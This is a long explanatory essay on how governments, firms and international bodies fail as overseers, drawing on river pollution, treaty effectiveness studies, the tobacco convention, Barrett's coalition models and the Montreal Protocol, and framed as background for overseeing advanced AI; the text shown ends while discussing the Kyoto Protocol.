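# How governments, firms and international bodies fail as overseers, and what this means for overseeing advanced AI

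## What an overseer has to do, and where it can fail

An overseer is a body whose job is to check the conduct of others on behalf of a wider group and to correct it where needed. Examples include food inspectorates, company auditors and the agencies that inspect nuclear plants under international treaties. Overseeing the companies that train the most advanced AI models will require a government, a firm, an international organisation or some mixture of them, and all three have long records of failing at the job. A polluted river is an older and simpler case in which these failures are easier to see.

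Suppose five towns share a river, and the town furthest upstream has a factory. The factory makes something people want and provides jobs, but it lets its waste run into the river. The price its customers pay covers labour and materials, but not the damage the waste does downstream. A chapter on the economist Ronald Coase (Essential Scholars, 2023) lists the ways river pollution harms people downstream: a less pleasant riverside park, poorer kayaking and fishing, an ecosystem short of oxygen, and extra treatment for the water supply. Economists call such damage an externality, meaning an effect on people who had no part in the transaction that caused it.

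The towns may not need an overseer. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties could settle the matter themselves. His example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops, where a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he loses that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle. On the river, the waste would stop whenever the harm downstream exceeded the cost of stopping it, and the law would determine only who paid whom.

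Coase himself called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing very unrealistic. Someone has to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side keeps to it. With five towns and thousands of households, the costs of doing this can easily exceed the gain. Coase thought government regulation was especially likely to help when, as here, many people are involved.

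The towns face a further obstacle on their own side. A clean river is a public good, which means it benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a scheme to treat and monitor the water costs 100 a year and is worth 30 to each of the five towns, or 150 in all. If they split the cost equally, each town pays 20 and ends up 10 better off. But if one town drops out and the other four carry on, it pays nothing and ends up 30 better off. The four now pay 25 each and still gain 5. If a second town drops out, the remaining three must pay about 33 each for a benefit of 30, and the scheme collapses even though all five towns wanted it.

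Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others is free riding. The political economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in 1965. As Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, summarises it, rational individuals will not advance a group's common goals at their own expense unless someone coerces them. (How many members hold out in practice is a question for coalition models, which economists have applied to treaties.)

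The effect is measurable but fairly small on American rivers. The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorise states to issue and enforce their own pollution permits. States gained this power in different years, and *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman, 2004) uses those differences to track how water quality at some 500 monitoring stations changed as states took over. Quality was about 4% lower at stations downstream of an authorised state. Sigman estimated that this cost people downstream roughly $17 million in 1983. Because she measured the water itself, her study can't determine whether lax permits, thin monitoring or weak enforcement was responsible.

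Her account of the programme also illustrates the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent that has better information and its own interests. The EPA is the principal and the states are its agents. By 1995 the states carried out 81% of inspections under the Act. When Arkansas refused to impose federal discharge limits on its towns' sewage works, the EPA's regional office said it could only respond by taking back the whole programme, which it called unrealistic. Delegation on the imaginary river would involve more steps, with residents relying on their councils, the councils on a river authority, and the authority on its inspectors.

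### Six tasks

If the towns do set up a river authority, it has six things to get right, roughly in this order.

1. Joining: the parties whose conduct matters have to accept the authority. It fails if the factory's town stays out, since the authority then supervises only the towns that do the least harm.
2. Finding out: the authority has to learn what goes into the water. It fails if inspectors take samples at noon and the factory empties its tanks at night.
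3. Judging: someone has to work out what the findings mean and how much they matter. Staff can hold accurate readings and still misread them, or lean toward the factory's view of them, as happens under regulatory capture.
4. Deciding: a judgement has to turn into a decision. If the authority's board needs the consent of every town, the factory's town can withhold it, and nothing happens.
5. Sanctioning: the decision has to carry consequences that change behaviour. A fine that costs less than a filter becomes one more running cost for the factory.
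6. Revising: the rules have to change when the facts do. The factory may switch to a new solvent while the authority goes on testing for the old one.

If each of the six tasks succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance is about 74%. For the authority as a whole to succeed 90% of the time, each task would have to succeed a little over 98% of the time.

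Treating the failures as independent is a simplification, and it can make the estimate too low or too high. Failures often have a common cause. For example, a town that resents the authority may both obstruct its inspectors and vote down its fines. When tasks tend to fail together, there are more occasions on which they all succeed. The authority would succeed 90% of the time if the six tasks always failed together, but only 40% of the time if no two ever failed on the same occasion. The calculation also assumes that every failure is total and final. In practice, a mediocre inspection still catches something, and an authority that is good at revising can correct its earlier mistakes.

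Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in the same way for American federal programmes, and got odds so low that the success of any programme looked like a paradox. Alexander (1989) re-examined their model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that the result depended on its assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how programmes proceed. The 90% and 95% above have no empirical basis either. But his criticism does not refute the weaker claim that an overseer can be good at every one of its tasks and still fail often.

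### Compared with what?

An overseer that works 53% of the time sounds poor, but whether the towns should want it depends on what they would have otherwise.

The untreated waste is a market failure because private dealings leave people worse off than they would be under some attainable arrangement. Government failure occurs when an intervention produces a worse result than an available alternative. For example, the river authority might order an expensive filter that removes nothing harmful. In a 1964 passage that Cole quotes, Coase complained that economists spent their time on ideal systems when the real task was "choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

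In *Information and Efficiency*, Harold Demsetz (1969) wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other and to use the ideal only as a yardstick for all of them. He was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that markets would put too little money into invention and that government or some other non-profit body would have to finance it. Demsetz agreed that the market fell short of the ideal, but he objected to what he called the nirvana approach, which meant setting a real institution beside an ideal one and declaring the real one inefficient because it fell short. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints his objection at length.

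In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Peirce illustrates the error with a story from the economist George Stigler. A judge at a singing contest hears the first soprano make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

Demsetz named three fallacies behind the approach, and each is easy to commit in the river example. Concluding that an authority must do better because bargaining has failed is the "grass is always greener" fallacy. Counting all the damage from the waste as avoidable loss, as if prevention were free, is the "free lunch" fallacy. Proposing a plan that works only if inspectors never tire and never hope for a job at the factory is the "people could be different" fallacy.

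Those who cite this argument tend to be wary of regulation, and Peirce uses it to urge regulators to be humble. But it applies equally to people who would rather have no overseer. Cole points out that Demsetz had broken his own rule two years earlier, in a well-known article on property rights. Demsetz dwelt there on how much it would cost a community to regulate land it held in common, and concluded that private ownership was better without estimating what the change would cost. Following the legal scholar Neil Komesar, Cole also describes the cycle that results when nobody makes the full comparison. A market failure prompts a government solution, and when that fails too, people call for a market solution.

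Coase listed doing nothing as an alternative alongside the market, the firm and government regulation, and expected it to be the best choice fairly often, because regulation is expensive. Suppose the waste does 150 of damage a year, the authority costs 40 to run, and its orders cost the factory another 20. If the authority prevents half the damage, the gain is 75 against costs of 60, so even a very imperfect overseer is worth having. If it prevents only a third, the gain is 50, and the towns and the factory together would be better off without it. Coase believed economists and policy-makers generally overestimated the advantages of regulation, but he added that even if this was right, only a study of actual results could show where regulation should stop.

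### Governments, firms and international organisations

The alternatives also differ in how much power they have over the parties. A government can order the factory to fit a filter and send the police if the factory refuses. Taxpayers pay for this whether they approve or not, and the only way to escape the government's authority is to leave its territory, which is usually easier for a company than for a town. Coase called government a kind of super-firm, except that an ordinary firm faces competitors who might do the same job more cheaply. A regulator has no such competitors, so it can perform poorly for a long time.

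A firm can give orders only to people who have agreed to take them. Within that limit, it can deal with an externality without negotiating with anyone. For example, a company that owned both a factory and the fisheries downstream would weigh the harm to the fish against the factory's output. Coase thought this would not work for a problem such as city smoke, which affects so many people and activities that no single firm could manage them all. A firm's owners and customers pay for the overseeing it does, and its staff, customers and investors can leave.

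An international organisation is usually in the weakest position. Its members are governments, which fund it, can decline to join and in most cases can leave, and it has no police to make them comply. If the river crossed a border, the towns below would depend on such an organisation or on direct talks between the two countries. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, modelled the location of major dams around the world and found more of them in stretches of river some distance upstream of a foreign country, which is consistent with countries free riding on their neighbours. They found some evidence that water treaties and multinational finance reduce the problem. The evidence on pollution is weaker. Sigman (2001), in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, reported that free riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers, but her estimates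 were sensitive to whether she allowed for differences between countries.

The contrast with government is less sharp in practice than on paper, though. The federal agency above Arkansas had the legal power to take back the state's permits, but did not think it could use that power.

### Purpose and effect

Judging whether an overseer has failed requires some idea of success. From here on, a good collective outcome means that the overseer achieves its stated purpose and that the people concerned, including those on the factory's side, are better off for it. Coase insisted that harm of this kind is reciprocal, since protecting the towns means harming the factory. He borrowed an example from Stigler in which waste in a stream kills the fish, and the question is whether the fish are worth more or less than the product that the pollution makes possible. A river authority whose stated purpose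 is "clean water" could achieve it by closing the factory and still leave the five towns poorer on balance.

The effect of oversight can also differ from its purpose because the overseer measures that purpose badly. China's central government wanted cleaner rivers overall, and from 2003 it linked the promotion of local officials to readings from water-monitoring stations. A station registers only the pollution that comes from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compared polluting firms on either side of the stations and found that those just upstream emitted over 57% less chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, than those just downstream. The upstream firms were also more than 24% less productive, largely because they had spent heavily on equipment to cut emissions. The productivity gap appeared only after the readings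 began to count for promotion, and it came mostly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of being promoted.

Water quality did improve under this regulation. The average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial emissions fell nationally after 2003. He and colleagues estimate, from earlier work on water quality and health, that an improvement of that size would cut the national rate of digestive cancer by 5.8%. They also estimate that the regulation had an economic cost of more than 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007. But officials concentrated their efforts where a station would register them, so people living just downstream of a station benefited much less than you would expect from its readings. Hiring outsiders to run the stations does not necessarily help, because they are also agents with their own interests. China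 did this for air quality in 2016, and Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that reported pollution then kept falling for years, while satellite measures stayed flat after an initial drop.

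## How often treaties and public programmes achieve their aims

The success rates in the river example were only illustrations. Real ones are hard to find. The largest attempt to measure them concerns international treaties, many of which set up overseers or ask governments to oversee each other. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combines the results of existing statistical studies of treaties' effects.

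The work took ten years. Steven Hoffman, the international lawyer who led it, writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one overall estimate. The table shows the results by policy field from Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, and the number of treaties in each field from Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

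| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement mechanisms | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effect |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect |

The review also examined whether treaties worked better when they included procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only treaties with enforcement did better. Oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which suggests that watching governments may not be enough to change what they do.

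But the enforcement result rests on little evidence. The table shows that only two treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. The review therefore can't separate the effect of enforcement from anything else those two treaties had in common. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, so it doesn't explain their success. The oversight result is also ambiguous, since negotiators may settle for a reporting duty when they can't agree on anything stronger.

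Treaties negotiated among a handful of countries also did better than those negotiated among hundreds. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable to each other. Poirier and Hoffman add that negotiators may gradually weaken a text to satisfy more countries. They also found measurable effects for treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but none for treaties from UN agencies. Since economic bodies mostly produce economic treaties, this difference may reflect the trade result.

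### How far to trust the result

There are more than 250,000 treaties in the world, and the review covers about one in 4,700. Many of the rest are narrow agreements between two countries, which it left out. The treaties that researchers study are also not a random sample. A statistical study needs comparable figures from many countries over many years, and governments have counted imports for much longer than they have counted acts of torture. Researchers also have little reason to evaluate a treaty whose success nobody doubts, such as the one that governs international post, so treaties as a group may look less effective than they are.

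The researchers Kim and Bridgewater have proposed a partial remedy for environmental treaties. According to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, they want governments to set up a permanent, independent expert body to map regularly which parts of the whole treaty system work.

Another difficulty is deciding what a treaty was supposed to do. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), accepted any measurable outcome related to health or the conditions that affect it, including conflict, employment, trade and water supply, and treated all of them as equally important. As a result, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gets credit for reducing child labour and easing migration, although its negotiators were mainly trying to cut tariffs. Trade treaties can also show results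 more easily, because a tariff cut acts directly on the price of imports, whereas a human rights treaty improves the figures only if ministers, police officers and judges all change what they do.

To put such different outcomes on one scale, the team converted the results to z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. It is larger when the effect is larger or the data are more plentiful, so a small effect on well-recorded trade can score higher than a large effect on poorly recorded abuses. A finding of "no measurable effect" can therefore mean that there was a real effect but the data were too poor to reveal it.

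The hardest part of judging a treaty's effect is working out what would have happened without it. Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random. If governments sign when they are already planning to reform, a simple comparison will make the treaty seem to have caused reforms that were coming anyway. If they sign because a problem is getting worse, the treaty will seem to have made it worse. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that statistical studies can also find effects where none exist. Two things that both drift steadily over time will often appear related when neither influences the other.

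The review found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did more harm than any other treaty it covered. Countries that ratified the convention had worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards, and no better health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign to win diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking their word. But researchers who have looked for such rewards have found little sign of them. The result may be partly due to the measurements, which included ratings based on Amnesty International's reports. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the years. If he is right, a country whose conduct never changed would have received steadily worse scores.

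Studies that looked for a change when countries signed a treaty found the largest effects. Those that looked at ratification found much smaller effects, and those that looked at the treaty's entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier conclude that negotiating and signing a treaty, with the publicity and contact between officials this involves, may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties when they were already changing their policies for other reasons.

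### The tobacco convention

The same group also studied a single treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Adopted in 2003, it binds 181 countries and promotes policies such as tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places and warnings on packets. There is good evidence that these policies reduce smoking where governments fully carry them out. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) examined whether the treaty itself had affected how much people smoke worldwide.

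The study used figures on cigarettes smoked per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Nearly every country had joined the treaty, so there was no good comparison group of countries outside it. The study therefore used a quasi-experimental method, which looked for the kind of break an experiment would produce and estimated statistically what would have happened without the treaty. This approach was rare, and an earlier search of quantitative evaluations of international law had found only one quasi-experiment, on tax treaties.

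The team estimated in two ways what consumption would have been without the treaty. One, an interrupted time series, assumed that the existing trend would have continued. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and their figures imply that by 2003 it was falling by roughly 30 cigarettes a year. A successful treaty should have sped up this decline, but the estimated yearly change was 24 cigarettes higher than the trend predicted, which means the decline slowed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 cigarette below the trend to 49 above it, so the slowdown could have been due to chance. The interval rules out all but a very small immediate improvement, though a gradual one remained possible.

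Their event model instead predicted each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that had held before 2003. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 cigarettes a year more than predicted. This was well within the model's margin of error, since only a gap of at least 364 would have been significant at the 95% level. The model was therefore not sensitive enough to detect even a treaty that had cut annual consumption by 300 cigarettes per adult.

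The worldwide figure also combined opposite results from richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more than predicted. Hoffman and colleagues offer several explanations. The European Union required countries that wanted to join to adopt strict tobacco controls. Rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, whose governments often lacked the capacity to carry out the policies they had adopted. Tobacco companies may also have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules, in which case the treaty helped some countries while harming others.

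The team repeated the analysis with different starting dates, including the year each country became legally bound, and ran 42 further checks without finding a worldwide effect. They acknowledge that ten years may have been too short and that their methods can't establish cause with certainty. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Paraje and colleagues looked at how many people smoke rather than how many cigarettes they buy, and concluded that ratifying the treaty had reduced smoking. The treaty's effect therefore remains in dispute, although both results could be right, because the number of smokers can fall while those who remain smoke more.

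### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments mostly do what their treaties require. This is consistent with the review's findings, because a government complies whenever its conduct matches the rule, even if the rule did not change that conduct.

A treaty that most countries break can achieve more than one they all comply with. Suppose ten countries each plan to catch 100 tonnes of fish. If a treaty limits each of them to 105 tonnes, all ten comply without reducing their catch. If the limit is 60 tonnes, four countries might meet it while the other six only get down to 80. Compliance is then 40%, but the total catch falls from 1,000 tonnes to 720.

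The difference between these treaties is their depth, or how far a treaty requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. A well-known debate in international law depends on how deep most treaties are. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally intend to keep their agreements. In their view, a government negotiates a treaty to suit its interests and then hands it to officials who routinely follow rules. When a government falls short, they argued, it is usually because the text was ambiguous, the state lacked the money or administrative capacity to do what it promised, or the changes needed more time.

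On this view, the remedy is to clarify the rules, have governments report on their progress and help those that are struggling, because penalties rarely address the cause. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes the Chayeses as calling the effort to put deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time".

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high and that enforcement played little part in it. They argued that most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway, as with the limit of 105 tonnes. Countries have more to gain by cheating on a demanding treaty, so a treaty that would greatly change behaviour needs a stronger threat of punishment. If they are right, we can't infer how governments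 would behave under a demanding treaty from a record drawn mainly from undemanding ones.

The evidence doesn't settle the argument. The tobacco convention fits the Chayeses' view, since weak administration in poorer countries is a plausible reason for its poor results. Hoffman's review gives Downs and his colleagues some support, since enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help, but that finding rests on two treaties. Shallow agreements can also become deeper. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals began with partial cuts and later required countries to phase the chemicals out. An overseer can conclude very little from a high compliance rate until someone has worked out what the parties would have done without the rule.

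### Public programmes and private ones

National governments can compel people in ways that treaty bodies can't, but they also have highly publicised failures. In *A Cascade of Failures* (2014), the public administration scholar Paul Light counted 41 important failures of the US federal government between 2001 and mid-2014. They included the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks, the response to Hurricane Katrina, the broken launch of the government's health insurance website and the long waits at veterans' hospitals. He traced them to bad policy, too few resources, confused organisation, poor leadership and damaged agency cultures.

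Light chose his cases from news stories that the public had followed closely, so the list is a useful guide to how large failures happen. It doesn't show how often they happen, because it doesn't include the total number of government undertakings. The 41 failures would be 41% of the total if the government had 100 undertakings of comparable importance in those years, but about 2% if it had 2,000. A list built from the news also misses slow failures that weren't reported and nearly everything that went well, such as pensions paid on time. The total is also missing from Light's earlier survey, in which some 450 professors rated the federal government's greatest achievements since the Second World War and put the rebuilding of Europe first.

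Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, avoided this problem by collecting data on large projects whether or not they had gone wrong. With Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, he compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Almost nine in ten projects cost more than forecast, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. Railways had the largest overruns, averaging about 45%. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years, so the three suspected that promoters were deliberately understating costs to get projects approved.

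Flyvbjerg's later collection of more than 16,000 projects includes private as well as public ones. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of these projects met their cost and time targets, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

These figures measure projects against their own forecasts, which is a demanding test when the forecasts are too optimistic. A railway that costs 45% more than its promoters said may still be worth building, and Demsetz's objection to comparing real institutions with ideal ones applies here too. Public projects should be compared with what a private builder would have done, and on the limited evidence available, private builders do not seem much better. Private investors paid for the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, which cost about 80% more to build than forecast. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471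 computing projects in 2011 and found that the average project went 27% over budget and that one in six went over by about 200%. They saw little difference between public agencies and private companies, but 92% of their sample was public, so the comparison includes fairly few companies.

### Smallpox and air travel

Smallpox still infected more than 10 million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner et al., 1988), puts the cost of the campaign at about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international sources.

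The campaign first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In eastern Nigeria, a team short of vaccine instead looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The disease stopped spreading even though much of the population had no protection, and the campaign then adopted this method elsewhere. The campaign had an unusually good record on the sixth task, revising, and its staff could tell within weeks whether a change had worked.

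Air travel has become safer over a much longer period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight worldwide fell roughly 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for some of this improvement, and no one can say exactly how much safety regulators contributed.

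However, the way the industry handles failure has probably helped. International rules require the country where an airliner crashes to open an investigation, solely to prevent another accident and not to assign blame. In the United States, the agency that investigates crashes is separate from the one that writes the safety rules, so it can criticise those rules freely. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence through a NASA scheme. None of this prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The risk is also still many times higher in some countries than in others, even though nearly all have signed the same aviation treaty, so much depends on how national authorities and airlines apply the common rules.

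Smallpox and air crashes share some features that helped overseers. Almost nobody benefits from either. Governments wanted to be rid of the disease, and an airline that has a crash loses the aircraft and many of its customers, so overseers were largely asking people to do what they already had reason to do. Failure was also hard to hide, because smallpox leaves a distinctive rash and a crashed airliner leaves wreckage. Overseers could learn something specific from each case or crash, and they had the staff and authority to act on it. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, both efforts demanded a great deal of work but offered relatively little reward for cheating.

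The nature of the problem mattered at least as much as the quality of the organisation. In 1955 the World Health Organization also began trying to eradicate malaria, with a much larger budget than it later had for smallpox. But people can carry malaria without showing symptoms, there was no vaccine, and mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide the campaign relied on. The organisation gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, while its smallpox campaign was succeeding.

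## Why states stay out of agreements they would gain from

Governments often stay out of agreements that would make all of them better off, and a small game shows why.

Suppose 20 states share a problem such as overfishing. Each state that restrains itself gives up 10 units of benefit and provides 3 units to each of the 20 states, itself included. A state acting alone would give up 10 to gain 3, so none will act alone. If all 20 restrain themselves, each gives up 10, gains 60 and ends up 50 better off.

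Each state now decides whether to join a treaty, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would get 9 each at a cost of 10, so they wouldn't act. Four members would get 12 each, a net gain of 2. The table shows what one member gets if it stays and if it leaves.

| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop |
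| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four carry on |
| 20 | 50 | 57, because the other 19 carry on |

Only the treaty with four members is stable. Those four gain 2 each and the 16 states outside gain 12 each, for a total of 200 out of a possible 1,000.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) derives the general rule for games of this kind. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above what a state gives up through restraint divided by the benefit its restraint brings to each state. Here the division is 10 by 3, so the treaty has four members. The rule doesn't depend on how many states exist, so with 200 states instead of 20 the treaty would still have four members, and the loss would be far greater.

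More states join a treaty when each member's restraint is worth less. Suppose one state's restraint gave each state, including itself, only 0.52. A treaty of 19 would leave its members worse off, because each would give up 10 and get back 9.88. The treaty would therefore collapse if any one state left, so all 20 would stay, but each would gain only 0.4. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation on a global problem only when they have little to gain from it.

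### Why threats don't solve the problem

Barrett argues that the 20 states could not hold a larger treaty together by threatening to stop cooperating for good if any state leaves, because nobody would carry out the threat. Game theorists have long known that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of patient players who keep meeting, but governments can always meet again and renegotiate. After one state left, the other 19 would each give up 47 a year by punishing it. A clause that brings the treaty into force only when all 20 have ratified it has the same weakness, because if 19 ratified, they would do better to drop the clause and go ahead.

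Barrett also tried a milder threat, under which the other states stop restraining themselves only until the offender has made amends by restraining itself while they do not. With 20 states, each of the others would get 3 by punishing the offender and 50 by forgiving it at once, so they would forgive it. With four states, each would get 3 by punishing and only 2 by forgiving, so the threat is believable. Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it and the others would want to carry out the punishment when someone doesn't.

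Barrett's model changes the dispute about compliance between the Chayeses and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. In one version, Barrett assumed that governments always keep their promises, as the Chayeses believe, and the treaty still stopped at four members because nothing obliged the other 16 governments to join. A member that cheats can do no worse than act as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep members in the treaty can also stop them cheating.

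Even a treaty that every government joins may not overcome free riding. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) points out that the members can all contribute too little, because a more demanding treaty would need punishments that nobody would impose.

The exact numbers depend on the strong assumptions that all states are identical, that each restrains itself either completely or not at all, and that each can see what the others are doing. Real states differ, and a large one may gain enough from its own restraint to act alone. But other models lead to the same pessimism. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two and found in both that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. His models also leave out trade and payments between states, which are the main ways of changing the game.

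### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

Suppose each pair of the 20 states also trades, which is worth 1 a year to each side, and that treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. If all 20 have joined, a state that leaves saves the 10 it gives up through restraint but loses the 3 it gains from that restraint and 19 in trade, so it stays. With only 12 members, an outsider gets 43 by staying out, 36 from the members' restraint and 7 from trade with the other outsiders, and would get 41 by joining. The tipping point is 13 members, and outsiders want to join only when membership is above it.

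Economists call this a coordination game, because each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Turning a free-rider problem into a coordination game is a big improvement, but it doesn't guarantee success. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, stress that linking an agreement to trade produces a coordination game "at best". Enough states still have to join to reach the tipping point, and members must be willing to give up trade with non-members.

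The Montreal Protocol of 1987 achieved both. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Conditions were unusually favourable. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer), scientists who agreed on the cause, and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. Barrett's calculations suggested that the benefits so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did.

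Poorer countries still had less reason to pay for a ban, and production could move to any country that stayed out. To discourage such moves, the Protocol banned trade in the chemicals with non-members. Members also threatened to ban trade in goods made with the chemicals, but never needed to do so. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members feared that factories would relocate. A trade ban would help keep relocation from undoing their own cuts, so they had a reason to impose it even at some cost to themselves.

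At a meeting in London in 1990, the members set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). By December 2025 the fund had authorised $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 developing countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*. The payments also made the trade threat fairer, because countries that had done little to cause the problem did not have to choose between an expensive ban and a boycott.

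But payments create their own free-rider problem, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. Payments also do not remove the need for threats. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would not comply, the other members signaled that they might restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol reported that they had ended almost all CFC production by 2010. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, were about 25% higher in 2014–2016 than their average for 2002–2012. The rise suggested that someone was making CFC-11 again. Follow-up work traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal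 Protocol*.

The Chinese government then cracked down on production, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that the world had probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government. The episode also shows how much the treaty relied on monitoring from outside it. Scientists found the violation by sampling air at remote sites, which anyone hiding a factory could not prevent.

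In 2016 the members extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Of 198 members, 176 have ratified this Kigali Amendment, but funding has fallen short of the estimated need. The Protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, less than the record $965 million the fund had received for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million was new, allAfrica reports. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries' stated emissions of one gas, HFC-23, do not match what scientists measure in the air.

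### Kyoto, Paris and climate clubs

Diplomats hoped a climate treaty could repeat Montreal's success. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrial countries, but it had no trade restrictions like Montreal's. Barrett complained that the negotiators had focused on targets and timetables when they should have first asked what kind of agreement anyone could enforce. He warned in 2000 that the treaty might never take effect, or might not last if it did. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, and Canada later withdrew. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes Røgeberg and colleagues, who later called Kyoto "a largely ineffective treaty".

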